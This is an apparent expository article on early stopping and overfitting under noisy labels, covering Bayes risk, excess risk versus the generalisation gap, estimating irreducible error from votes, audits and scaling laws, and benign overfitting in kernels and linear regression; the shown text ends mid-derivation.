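# Early stopping against overfitting in overparametrised models trained on noisy targets

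## Noise, exact fits and what early stopping does

Early stopping means ending a statistical model's training before the procedure is complete and keeping the model as it is at that point. Practitioners use it mainly against overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples better and better while its predictions on new examples get worse. Overfitting is more likely when the targets, the values the model learns to predict, contain noise. Noise is variation that nobody could predict from the inputs, such as when two patients with identical records recover differently or an annotator clicks the wrong button. A model with enough parameters can reproduce all the noise in its training data, but that particular noise does not recur in new data.

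Early stopping is older than deep learning. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2014) trace it to work in the 1970s on the Landweber iteration, a gradient method for solving linear equations from imperfect measurements. By 1989 Morgan and Bourlard, in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, were using performance on held-out data to decide when to stop training a neural network. In 2007 Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, derived a stopping rule by balancing the error from too crude a fit against the error from following the particular sample too closely.

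### Risk, floor and excess

A classifier might learn to tell cats from dogs from 1,000 labelled photographs. The standard theory, set out in Belkin's *Fit without fear* (2021), assumes that training examples and future examples come independently from the same distribution. A loss function scores each prediction. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Squared loss, the usual choice for numerical targets, is the square of the difference between prediction and target.

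The empirical risk of a predictor $f$ is its average loss on the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

If the classifier gets 20 of its 1,000 training photographs wrong, its empirical risk is 0.02. The population risk $R(f)$ is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. If the classifier would get 8% of all future photographs wrong, its population risk is 0.08. Nobody can compute this exactly, but a test set provides an estimate.

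The Bayes risk $R^*$ is the lowest population risk that any predictor can reach. If annotators mislabel 5% of the photographs of cats and dogs at random, even a predictor that always identifies the animal correctly disagrees with 5% of the labels, so the Bayes risk is 0.05. The Bayes risk also depends on the inputs, and may be lower for sharp photographs than for blurred thumbnails of the same animals. Better inputs or more careful labelling can therefore lower it, but a larger model or a different training procedure cannot.

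Excess risk is easy to confuse with the generalisation gap. Excess risk is population risk minus Bayes risk, here 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. It matters for the decision to stop because it is the only part of the error that training choices can reduce. The generalisation gap is population risk minus empirical risk, here 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. A practitioner can see this gap on a plot of training and test error, but cannot work out the excess risk from the plot without knowing the Bayes risk.

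A model interpolates when it fits the training set exactly, with zero squared loss in regression or every training label matched in classification. A degree-nine polynomial through ten points does this. A model is overparametrised when it has enough parameters to interpolate the training data, including the noise. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) gives the example of a linear classifier with 3,888 weights and 972 training examples, each with a one-in-ten chance of being mislabelled. Because there are more weights than examples, some setting of the weights almost surely matches every label, including the wrong ones.

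Gradient descent (GD) is the simplest way of moving towards such a fit. It starts from some initial weights $w_0$ and repeatedly takes a step of size $\gamma$ against the gradient of the empirical risk (or of a smooth stand-in for it, since the error rate itself has no useful gradient):

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma \nabla \hat R(w_t).$$

Each step of full-batch gradient descent uses all 1,000 photographs, whereas stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from one example or a small batch. An epoch is one pass through the training set, so with batches of ten photographs an epoch takes 100 steps. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (Wen, Teng and Zhang, 2022) analyses a version of SGD that visits every example once per epoch, in a new random order each time.

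A validation set is a fixed set of examples used to estimate population risk during training, but never to adjust the weights. With 1,500 labelled photographs, one might train on 1,000 and hold out 500, the 2-to-1 split that Prechelt gives as an example in *Early Stopping*.

### The generalisation gap of an exact fit

For a model that interpolates, the empirical risk is zero by definition. Its generalisation gap is then

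$$R(f) - \hat R(f) = R(f) = R^* + \bigl(R(f) - R^*\bigr) \ge R^*.$$

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) points out that the gap between an interpolating model's training and population risk equals its population risk, since its training risk is zero. This gap cannot be smaller than the Bayes risk, so on noisy data it must be large even if the model's predictions are the best possible. The size of the gap indicates harm only after the Bayes risk is subtracted.

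Belkin uses an extreme case to show that a large gap between training and test error can leave almost no room for improvement. He takes a two-class problem in which the inputs completely determine the true labels, and replaces 80% of the labels with coin tosses. Half of the tosses give the right label, so 40% of all labels end up wrong and the Bayes risk, the lowest error any model can achieve on new data, is 0.40. Any interpolating model therefore has a gap of at least 0.40, while guessing has an error rate of 0.50. In the experiments Belkin describes, kernel machines (which predict by a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples) fitted such labels exactly and still came very close to the Bayes risk on new data.

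The same case is a problem for classical bounds, which cap the gap by a term that grows with the capacity of the model class (roughly, the variety of data it could fit) and shrinks with the number of examples. To be both true and informative here, such a bound would have to lie between 0.40 and 0.50. The usual measures of capacity contain no information about the noise level, so it is hard to see how a bound based on them could fall in that range.

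"20% label noise" can mean either that 20% of the labels are wrong or that someone replaced 20% of them with random labels. With two classes, random replacement makes only 10% of all labels wrong, so the floor is half as high. From here on, $p$ is the probability that a label is wrong.

### One label in five flipped

Suppose the pixels of each photograph determine its true class, and noise flips each label independently with probability $p = 0.2$ in both the training and test data. The best possible classifier predicts the true class and is wrong exactly when noise has flipped the test label. The Bayes risk is therefore 0.20.

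Now take a model that has fitted every training label and that handles a new photograph by finding a nearly identical one in the training set and copying its label. This is the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, about the simplest interpolating classifier there is. The two photographs share a true class, so the model is wrong when noise has flipped exactly one of the two labels:

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32.$$

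With probability 0.04, noise has flipped both the training label and the test label, so the model repeats a wrong label that matches the test label. The floor accounts for 0.20 of the total of 0.32, and the excess risk for the other 0.12. The generalisation gap is the full 0.32, so using it to measure the damage would overstate the damage by a factor of more than two and a half.

The calculation assumes a near-identical neighbour, which is rare in real data sets, but the result still holds in the limit as the data set grows. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ carries the first of the two labels, and let $R^*$ be the Bayes risk. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved that for every distribution the error of the nearest-neighbour rule tends to the average of $2\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))$, which is never more than $2R^*(1-R^*)$.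 The limiting error from copying the nearest label is therefore at most twice the Bayes risk. For the photographs, it equals $2R^*(1-R^*)$ exactly, because each photograph has the same probability of carrying a wrong label.

It often helps to know how the same model would score against the true labels. Let $e$ be that clean error, the probability that the prediction differs from the true class. Against noisy test labels the model is wrong in two cases: its prediction was right and noise flipped the label, with probability $(1-e)p$, or its prediction was wrong and noise left the label alone, with probability $e(1-p)$. Adding the two gives

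$$\text{noisy error} = p + (1-2p) \times \text{clean error}.$$

Buna and colleagues use this identity to convert between clean and noisy error. In the copying model, a copied label differs from the true class with probability 0.20, so the noisy error should be 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.32, which matches the earlier result. The best classifier has zero clean error, so its noisy error is the floor of 0.20.

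Noisy test labels raise every model's error by the same constant and shrink the differences between models by the factor $1-2p$, here 0.6, but they don't change the ranking. On average, a validation set with randomly flipped labels therefore favours the same stopping time as a clean one, but it needs more examples to detect the smaller differences. At $p = 0.5$ the factor is zero, so every model scores 0.50 and validation can't distinguish between them, however many examples it uses.

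The identity also matters when reading published figures, because the copying model's excess risk is 0.12 on noisy test labels and 0.20 on cleaned ones. The identity holds for error rates but not for the logistic loss, and it assumes that labels are flipped at the same rate for all examples. That assumption fails when annotators confuse some breeds more than others, and then even the ranking of models by noisy test error may be wrong.

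The following table shows the same calculation for five models, with equal numbers of cats and dogs and results averaged over the random flips. The voting model predicts the majority label among three near-identical training photographs. If the photograph being classified is in the training set, it is one of the three.

| Model | Empirical risk | Clean error | Population risk | Generalisation gap | Excess risk |
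|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the true class everywhere | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the labels of training photographs, predicts the true class elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Takes a vote of three near-identical photographs | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Copies the nearest photograph | 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Always answers "cat" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |

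Comparing gaps does not show which model is better when the models fit the training data to different degrees. Here the worst model has no gap, while the model that repeats its training labels has a gap of 0.20 and does as well on new photographs as any model can. If two models both interpolate, the difference in their gaps equals the difference in their excess risk, because both have the same irreducible error.

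Some existing learners behave much like the one in the second row. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, trained five kinds of classifier on 4,096 examples of an artificial task with a Bayes risk of 0.15. All five had a training error of 0.001. A learner built for the purpose, which looks up the stored label for inputs it has seen and otherwise takes a smoothed vote, had an excess risk of 0.001. The excess risk was 0.005 for a random forest, an ordinary method that averages many decision trees, 0.125 for the nearest-neighbour rule and 0.131 for a single fully grown decision tree. The random forest was therefore nearly optimal despite a gap of about 0.154, which is known as benign overfitting. Excess risk made up almost half of the single tree's gap of 0.280.

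The limit formula predicts an excess of only 0.10 for the nearest-neighbour rule on that task. Sixteen of the input features carry no information, so presumably many of the "nearest" examples were close in those features but different in the one that mattered.

### The same account in squared loss

For numerical targets the bookkeeping is cleaner. Let the target be $Y = \eta(X) + \varepsilon$, where $\eta(X)$ is the average target at that input and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Belkin and colleagues start from the fact that the risk of any predictor $\hat\eta$ splits exactly into floor and excess:

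$$R(\hat\eta) = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\eta(X) - \eta(X))^2\bigr].$$

A model that copies the target of a near-identical training point predicts $\eta(X) + \varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ is the noise in that older observation. Its error is $\varepsilon - \varepsilon'$. Because the two noise terms are independent, the expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$, of which half is the floor and half is excess. If thermometer readings scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the floor is 4 and the copying model's expected squared error is 8. The relative increase was smaller in classification, from a floor of 0.20 to 0.32, because two flips can cancel, which two continuous errors almost never do.

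Averaging reduces the excess risk that comes from fitting noise exactly. A model that predicts the mean of $k$ near-identical observations has a risk of $\sigma^2(1 + 1/k)$, which is 4.4 for ten thermometer readings. The model no longer interpolates, because the mean misses each individual reading. Belkin describes this move from one neighbour to several as the standard remedy for the nearest-neighbour rule. It gives up the exact fit to remove most of the excess risk. Early stopping is meant to make the same trade-off for models that learn by gradient steps.

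### Ending training at an intermediate iterate

GD produces a sequence of weights $w_0, w_1, w_2, \dots$, and each of them, the iterates, is a complete model that one could put to use. Training to the end means taking the last, or the limit towards which they tend. Early stopping means taking $w_t$ for some earlier $t$. The population risk at step $t$ is

$$R(w_t) = R^* + \text{excess risk at step } t,$$

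and only the second term depends on $t$. Stopping can reduce excess risk, and it can never touch the floor. That puts a ceiling on what anyone can win by it: the excess risk at the end of training minus the lowest excess risk along the way. If training on the photographs ends with a model that copies labels, no stopping time can improve its test error by more than 0.12. If it ends with the model in the second row of the table, no stopping time can improve it at all, in spite of the gap of 0.20.

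Training can also stop too early. At $w_0$ the model has learned nothing, and for a while afterwards its excess risk comes from patterns it has not yet learned. The oracle stopping time is the step at which total excess risk is lowest. Finding it exactly would require the population risk at every step, which is unknown in practice.

Most textbooks show the training loss falling throughout training, while the test loss falls and then rises. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, summarise the usual explanation, which is that a model first learns structure that many examples share and only later fits the labels that the inputs cannot predict. A rough reason is that thousands of cat photographs push the weights in much the same direction, while each wrong label pushes them in a different one. On this account, early stopping ends training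 when the model has learned most of the pattern and little of the noise.

In many experiments, performance on unseen data worsens as the model fits its training data more closely. In one of their 1989 runs, Morgan and Bourlard trained a network with ten times as many weights as input measurements on artificial data with heavy noise in the inputs. Between 5,000 and 10,000 iterations, training accuracy rose from 47.2% to 91.1%, while test accuracy fell from 40.5% to 28.1%. Under GD, the excess risk of the linear classifier with 3,888 weights first fell, then rose as the classifier approached interpolation. Wen and colleagues flipped between 10% and 60% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, for 200 epochs. Validation accuracy rose and then dropped in every case, and the drop was sharper at higher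 noise levels.

A widening gap between training and test loss doesn't show that further training is doing harm. As a model approaches interpolation, its training loss goes to zero, so the gap must grow to at least the Bayes risk whether the test loss is rising, flat or still falling. The evidence of harm is a rise in the test loss itself, which can be hard to spot because real curves are jagged. Prechelt shows a validation curve with 16 local minima before severe overfitting sets in.

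Validation error does not always rise late in training. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, Wen and colleagues found that the same kind of network reached interpolation without losing validation performance, whereas a larger network on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs with a known share of bad labels, performed best in the middle of a 500-epoch run. This contrast is consistent with the view that noise makes early stopping necessary, but the experiments of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová are not.

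They trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 randomly labelled photographs of cars, a fifth of the training set, then measured the error on new cats and dogs. Small and shallow networks followed the textbook curve. Large, deep convolutional networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting all the random labels, and their error rose little afterwards. The pattern persisted when cats and dogs received the random labels instead of cars. This is hard to square with the collapse that Wen and colleagues saw under flipped labels. Network size probably explains part of the difference, since the final accuracy in Wen and colleagues' experiments improved as they made the network wider.

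## Estimating the lowest achievable error before training

Early stopping can reduce only the excess risk, which is the part of a model's error above the Bayes risk. A training curve doesn't show how large that part is, so a practitioner needs an estimate of the Bayes risk. The estimate also helps identify a suspiciously low training loss. The best possible predictor has not adapted to the sample, so its training error should be close to the Bayes risk. If the Bayes risk is 0.20 and there are 1,000 training photographs, that error would lie between about 0.175 and 0.225 in 95% of samples. A model with a training error of 0.10 has therefore almost certainly fitted some of the noise. Fitting noise doesn't necessarily make a model predict new data worse, as Nikolaou's nearly optimal random forest showed.

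### Sources of irreducible noise

Some outcomes are effectively random, such as the number that comes up on a roulette wheel. Others are determined by something missing from the model's inputs. For example, a patient's recovery may depend on a gene that nobody tested. Annotators may disagree about a blurred photograph, so its label depends on who looked at it. People also click the wrong button or enter a result in the wrong patient's file.

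Most of this noise is irreducible only while the inputs and the labelling method stay fixed. Rechecking the files removes recording mistakes, and majority votes reduce the effect of disagreement. If 80% of annotators would label a photograph "cat" and the other 20% "dog", a single label will be "dog" with probability 0.20, but the majority of three independent labels will be "dog" with probability 0.104.

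Adding a feature can also lower the floor. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain record recover. The best guess is recovery for all of them, so the floor in zero-one loss is 0.30. If a blood test splits them into two equal groups with recovery rates of 95% and 45%, the best guess for the second group becomes non-recovery, and the floor drops to (0.05 + 0.45)/2 = 0.25.

The floor also depends on the loss. Classifiers usually train on log loss (the logistic loss, in two-class problems), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. If a label has probability $\eta$, the best prediction is $\eta$ itself, and its expected log loss is the entropy

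$$H(\eta) = -\eta \ln \eta - (1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta).$$

For the patients, the blood test lowers the log-loss floor from 0.61 to 0.44. A weaker test, with recovery rates of 85% and 55%, would leave the zero-one floor at 0.30, because recovery would still be the best guess for everyone, but it would lower the log-loss floor to 0.56. Judging a training log loss therefore requires the log-loss floor rather than an error rate.

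### Several votes per example

The most direct way to estimate the lowest achievable error is to have several people label each example. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues did this for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They had 2,571 online workers each sort 200 images into the ten classes, with an obvious image every 20 trials to check attention. Dropping 14 workers who did badly on the checks left 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, records the share of people who chose each class for each image. These shares, known as soft labels, estimate the probability of each label given the image.

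Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, turn soft labels into a floor for two-class problems. If example $i$ carries the first label with probability $\eta_i$, the best classifier is wrong on it with probability $\min(\eta_i, 1-\eta_i)$. The estimate is the average over the examples:

$$\hat R^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(\eta_i,\, 1-\eta_i).$$

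The method needs neither a model nor the images, which helps when the records are confidential. With exact soft labels for 10,000 examples, the estimate is within 0.007 of the true lowest achievable error with at least 95% probability. Averaging $H(\eta_i)$ instead estimates the lowest achievable log loss.

The following table applies both formulas to four photographs with five votes each.

| Image | Votes for cat | Votes for dog | Floor, zero-one loss | Floor, log loss |
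|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.673 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.15 | 0.293 |

Estimates of this kind are too low on average. If 80% of all annotators would call an image a cat, its true floors are 0.20 in zero-one loss and 0.500 in log loss. Five votes on that image are unanimous 33% of the time, which makes both estimates zero. They split four to one 42% of the time and three to two 26% of the time. Over all these outcomes, the estimates average 0.186 in zero-one loss and 0.380 in log loss. They fall below the true floors because both formulas are concave, so chance variation in the vote share lowers the average estimate. With a single vote per image, the estimate is always zero, however many images there are.

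With $m$ votes, the shortfall in log loss is roughly $1/(2m)$ unless nearly everyone agrees, so it is about 0.1 for five votes and 0.01 for fifty. For zero-one loss, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that the estimate is never biased upward. The bias shrinks like $1/m$ for examples with a clear majority, but may shrink only like $1/\sqrt{m}$ for evenly split ones. If every $\eta_i$ is at least $c$ away from one half, the shortfall is at most $(1-4c^2)/(8cm)$. For labels flipped with probability 0.2, $c$ is 0.3, so fifty votes keep the shortfall below 0.006.

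Ishida and colleagues trained classifiers on artificial data and put their predicted probabilities into the formula. The estimate was too low in three of four set-ups, probably because networks trained on ordinary labels tend to be overconfident.

### Votes collected under different conditions

Votes can also make the estimated floor too high. Ishida and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in four ways, such as animals against artefacts, and compared the estimated floor with the test error of a Vision Transformer, a large image classifier. The classifier's error was below the floor in all four cases, which is impossible if both numbers refer to the same labels. The researchers first suspected that the classifier had overfitted the test set, but its error was also below the floor on a newly collected test set.

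The more likely cause is a difference in how the two sets of labels were made. The creators of CIFAR-10 found their images by searching for class names, before shrinking them to 32 by 32 pixels. The CIFAR-10H workers saw only the shrunken versions, so they disagreed more. When Ishida and colleagues scored the classifier against labels drawn from the workers' votes, its error was equal to or slightly above the estimated minimum. The estimate was therefore reasonable for the workers' labels but too high for the original ones.

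Ushio and colleagues propose a correction that needs one label per example from the process of interest:

1. Sort the examples by soft label.
2. Find the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that comes closest, in squared error, to the actual labels in that order.
3. Use these new probabilities in the formula for the floor.

The estimate from this procedure, isotonic calibration, approaches the true floor as data grow, provided that the original soft labels rank the examples correctly. The usual calibration check is too weak to ensure an accurate floor because it compares predicted and true probabilities only on average. For example, it requires that about 70% of the examples with a prediction of 0.7 carry the label. If two equally common classes are perfectly separable, a constant prediction of 0.5 passes the check but gives a floor of 0.5, when the true floor is zero.

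Ishida and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable error in predicting acceptance decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, by calibrating the reviewers' average scores against the decisions. Their estimates range from 6.8% for 2017 to 9.6% for 2022. These estimates apply to predictors that see only the average score, and a predictor that could also read the reviews might do better.

### Differences between near-identical inputs

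For numerical targets, the Bayes risk under squared loss is the expected variance of the target given the input, which *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) identifies with the "residual variance" of nonparametric statistics. Repeated measurements estimate it without any model. As with the copying model, the squared difference between two independent measurements $Y$ and $Y'$ at the same input is on average twice the floor, so

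$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-Y')^2\bigr].$$

For the thermometers, halving the mean squared difference of 8 recovers the error floor of 4. A stopping rule can end training when the error reaches this noise level.

For two classes, the equivalent is the share $d$ of pairs whose labels disagree. This share estimates the average of $2\eta(1-\eta)$, which is also the limiting error of the nearest-neighbour rule. The classic bounds that Cover and Hart proved for that error in 1967 therefore bracket the Bayes risk:

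$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2} \;\le\; R^* \;\le\; d.$$

The photographs with one label in five flipped have $d = 0.32$, which puts the floor between 0.20 and 0.32. The true value is 0.20 because every photograph's label was equally likely to be flipped.

Few datasets contain exact repeats, so practitioners pair each example with its nearest neighbour. Any real difference between the two inputs then counts as noise, which makes the estimate too high. Duplicates make it too low, because a reading entered twice has the same error both times and contributes a difference of zero. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, compared three estimators that work from ordinary pairs of inputs and labels, with 2,500 simulations per scenario. The nearest-neighbour method was by far the most accurate. It will do less well on photographs compared pixel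 by pixel, since two pictures of the same cat can differ in almost every pixel.

### Audits of wrong labels

An audit re-examines existing labels and counts the wrong ones. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used datasets. They first flagged examples where a model gave another class a much higher probability than the existing label. Five online workers then checked each flagged example (only a sample of them in the largest datasets), and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers confirmed it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for the sketches of QuickDraw. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the unflagged labels.

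The 2021 audit found that 5.8% of ImageNet labels were wrong. In a more thorough study, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed none of the thousand classes. One pass was not enough, because the annotators kept finding cases that forced them to revise the class definitions. When they reviewed difficult images on which the AI model GPT-4o disagreed with them, they accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time.

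*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares this relabelling with an earlier one and finds that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the new annotations and 15.7% according to the older ones. The two careful audits disagree on whether the label is right for 14% of images, which is about as large as the error rate itself. Guo also shows that an audit should sample images at random, because checking only the hard ones would greatly overstate the noise. Among the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, 61% of the labels with a clear verdict were wrong.

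Even an accurate label error rate can differ from the Bayes risk. If annotators mistake one species of snake for another every time, a model can learn the mistake and agree with the labels, so the mistake doesn't raise the Bayes risk. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced wrong test labels more often than smaller ones, which suggests that many of the mistakes are predictable from the image. The Bayes risk on ImageNet's own labels could therefore be well below 12%. Pictures of several objects raise it, however. If a desk and a keyboard are equally prominent, either label is correct, but no model can reliably predict which one the dataset contains.

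### The constant term in a scaling law

Nobody can collect fifty independent continuations of every passage of text, so for language models researchers estimate the floor by extrapolation. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the average log loss per token. Researchers train many models of different sizes and fit a curve, a scaling law, to their final losses. The form that Hoffmann and colleagues used in 2022, in the work that produced the Chinchilla model, is

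$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the last two terms as the costs of too small a model and too little data. The constant $E$ stands for the unpredictability of language, since earlier words rarely determine the next one.

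Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the loss floor $E$ at 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published plot, repeated the fit and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting routine had stopped before it converged because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. A training loss of 1.75 would be above the original estimate of the floor but below the revised one.

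The two fits agree much more closely on the predicted loss than on the floor, $E$. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original equation gives a loss of 1.92 and the revised one gives 1.97. This gap is less than half the gap in $E$, because the fit with the lower $E$ also has a data term that shrinks more slowly. Observed losses constrain the sum of the terms. The split between the floor and the part that eventually vanishes comes only from the assumed shape of the curve.

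Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show how much the estimate of $E$ depends on the shape of the fitted curve. They raised the sum of the last two terms to a power, so that model size and data interact. Adding this one parameter lowered the fitted $E$ from 1.75 to 1.14 on their own training runs, and from 0.45 to 0.03 on another group's. On the original Chinchilla data, where the interaction is weaker, $E$ fell only from 1.91 to 1.85. Both curves closely matched the runs used to fit them, but the new one predicted much larger runs with an average error of 0.7% instead of 5.2%. Videau and colleagues don't conclude from the lower values that text is almost perfectly predictable, because none of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data cannot determine $E$. The reported uncertainties of 0.02 on the value of 1.75 and 0.06 on 1.14 cover only variation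 within each formula, which is far smaller than the difference between the two.

Even when the formula is held fixed, the same data can support very different predictions. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for alternative parameter values that fitted four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard solution. The alternatives' estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

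A precise value of $E$ would still be specific to one training recipe. It is the lowest loss that a family of models can approach on a particular mixture of text, and it includes the error from any pattern those models cannot learn at any size. It also depends on how the text is split into tokens, because longer tokens are harder to predict. An estimate from one model family is therefore a poor reference for judging the training loss of another.

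## What it costs to fit noisy data exactly

Models that fit noisy data exactly differ greatly in how far their risk exceeds the Bayes risk, as the nearest-neighbour rule and the random forest did in Nikolaou's experiment. An estimate of the Bayes risk is therefore not enough to predict how far above it a model will finish if training runs until it interpolates. For linear models, a formula predicts how much fitting the noise increases the risk from the eigenvalues of the data covariance (the spectrum), but the evidence for deep networks is mostly experimental.

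### Networks trained on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 a random class and trained ordinary networks on them without changing any settings. A small version of the image-recognition network Inception, with 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy but 9.8% test accuracy, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the original labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but it classified 85.8% of the test images correctly. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of about 1.3 million random labels.

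Researchers had often explained good test performance by limited capacity. Rademacher complexity measures capacity as a model class's average success at matching random labels of +1 and −1. These networks match random labels perfectly, so their complexity is close to the maximum of 1, and the resulting bound on the generalisation gap is too loose to rule out any gap. Both CIFAR-10 runs used the same network, images and algorithm, yet the gap was 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other. No quantity that ignores the labels can explain this difference, and that includes uniform stability too, which measures how much one training example can change the result in the worst case.

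Explicit regularisation didn't explain the results either. Weight decay and random cropping together raised test accuracy only from 85.8% to 89.1%, and the network still fitted every training label. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only $2n + d$ weights to produce any outputs on $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ features. For their CIFAR-10 images that is about 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the Inception network's.

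The runs with fully random labels are of little use for measuring the harm that noise does. If the test labels are random as well, the Bayes risk is 90%, so a network with 90% error has no excess risk. The runs with partly random labels are more informative. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, and their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

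### Kernel machines with noisy labels

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, examined how well kernel machines predict after fitting noisy labels exactly. These models have no hidden layers to train, and solving a linear system gives the interpolating solution directly. In one artificial task, two classes overlapped along one of 50 input coordinates, and the other 49 carried no information. The Bayes risk was 15.9%. Interpolating classifiers stayed within 5% of the optimum, even with added label noise.

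On a task with well-separated classes, adding 1% label noise increased the norm of the fitted function more than tenfold, while the test error stayed at about the Bayes risk. Belkin and his co-authors proved that with smooth kernels and noisy labels, this norm must grow almost exponentially with the number of examples. Most generalisation bounds for kernel machines increase with the norm, so they become useless as the dataset grows, even though the classifiers still generalise well.

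How quickly a model fit noise poorly predicted how much fitting it hurt test error. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a machine with a Laplace kernel, which has a sharp peak at zero distance, needed 4 epochs to fit the original labels and 7 to fit random ones. A machine with the smooth Gaussian kernel needed 20 and 873. Yet the two kernels had very similar test errors, with or without added noise, and early stopping improved both only slightly.

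### The cost of noise in linear regression

Linear regression shows why an exact fit can be nearly harmless. Let the target be $y = x^\top w^* + \varepsilon$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let there be more weights than the $n$ training examples. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the data exactly. GD on the squared loss, started from zero, converges to the one with the smallest norm, because every step adds a combination of the training inputs and only one interpolating solution is such a combination:

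$$\hat w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. Because $\hat w$ is linear in $y$, it is the sum of a fit to the true signal and a fit to the noise.

The eigenvectors of the data covariance divide the input space into directions, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs along direction $i$. The excess risk is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i (\hat w_i - w^*_i)^2,$$

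so an error in a weight matters little if the inputs hardly vary in that direction.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out how much the noise adds to this sum. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, state the result as part of a bound for regression with a ridge penalty. With the penalty set to zero, the calculation has three steps:

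1. Sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and find the smallest $k$ for which $\tilde\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i$ is at least a constant times $\lambda_{k+1}$. The first $k$ directions are the large ones and the rest form the tail.
2. Compute the effective dimension $D = k + \sum_{i>k} (\lambda_i/\tilde\lambda)^2$.
3. The noise contributes about $\sigma^2 D/n$ to the excess risk.

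The answer is correct up to constant factors if $k$ is a small fraction of $n$ and the inputs meet some technical conditions, which Gaussian inputs do.

Each large direction adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected test error, as usual when estimating one coefficient from $n$ noisy observations. To derive the tail term, suppose the tail has $M$ directions, all with the same small variance $\lambda$. The tail part of a training input $x_i$ has squared length about $M\lambda$, and the tail parts of two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of typical size $\lambda\sqrt{M}$. To fit the noise $\varepsilon_i$ in one example, the model can add the tail part of $x_i$, multiplied by $\varepsilon_i/(M\lambda)$, to its weights. This changes its prediction at $x_i$ by about $\varepsilon_i$, but its prediction for a new input by only about $\varepsilon_i/\sqrt{M}$. Over $n$ examples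 with independent noise, the squares of these changes to the new prediction add up to about $\sigma^2 n/M$.

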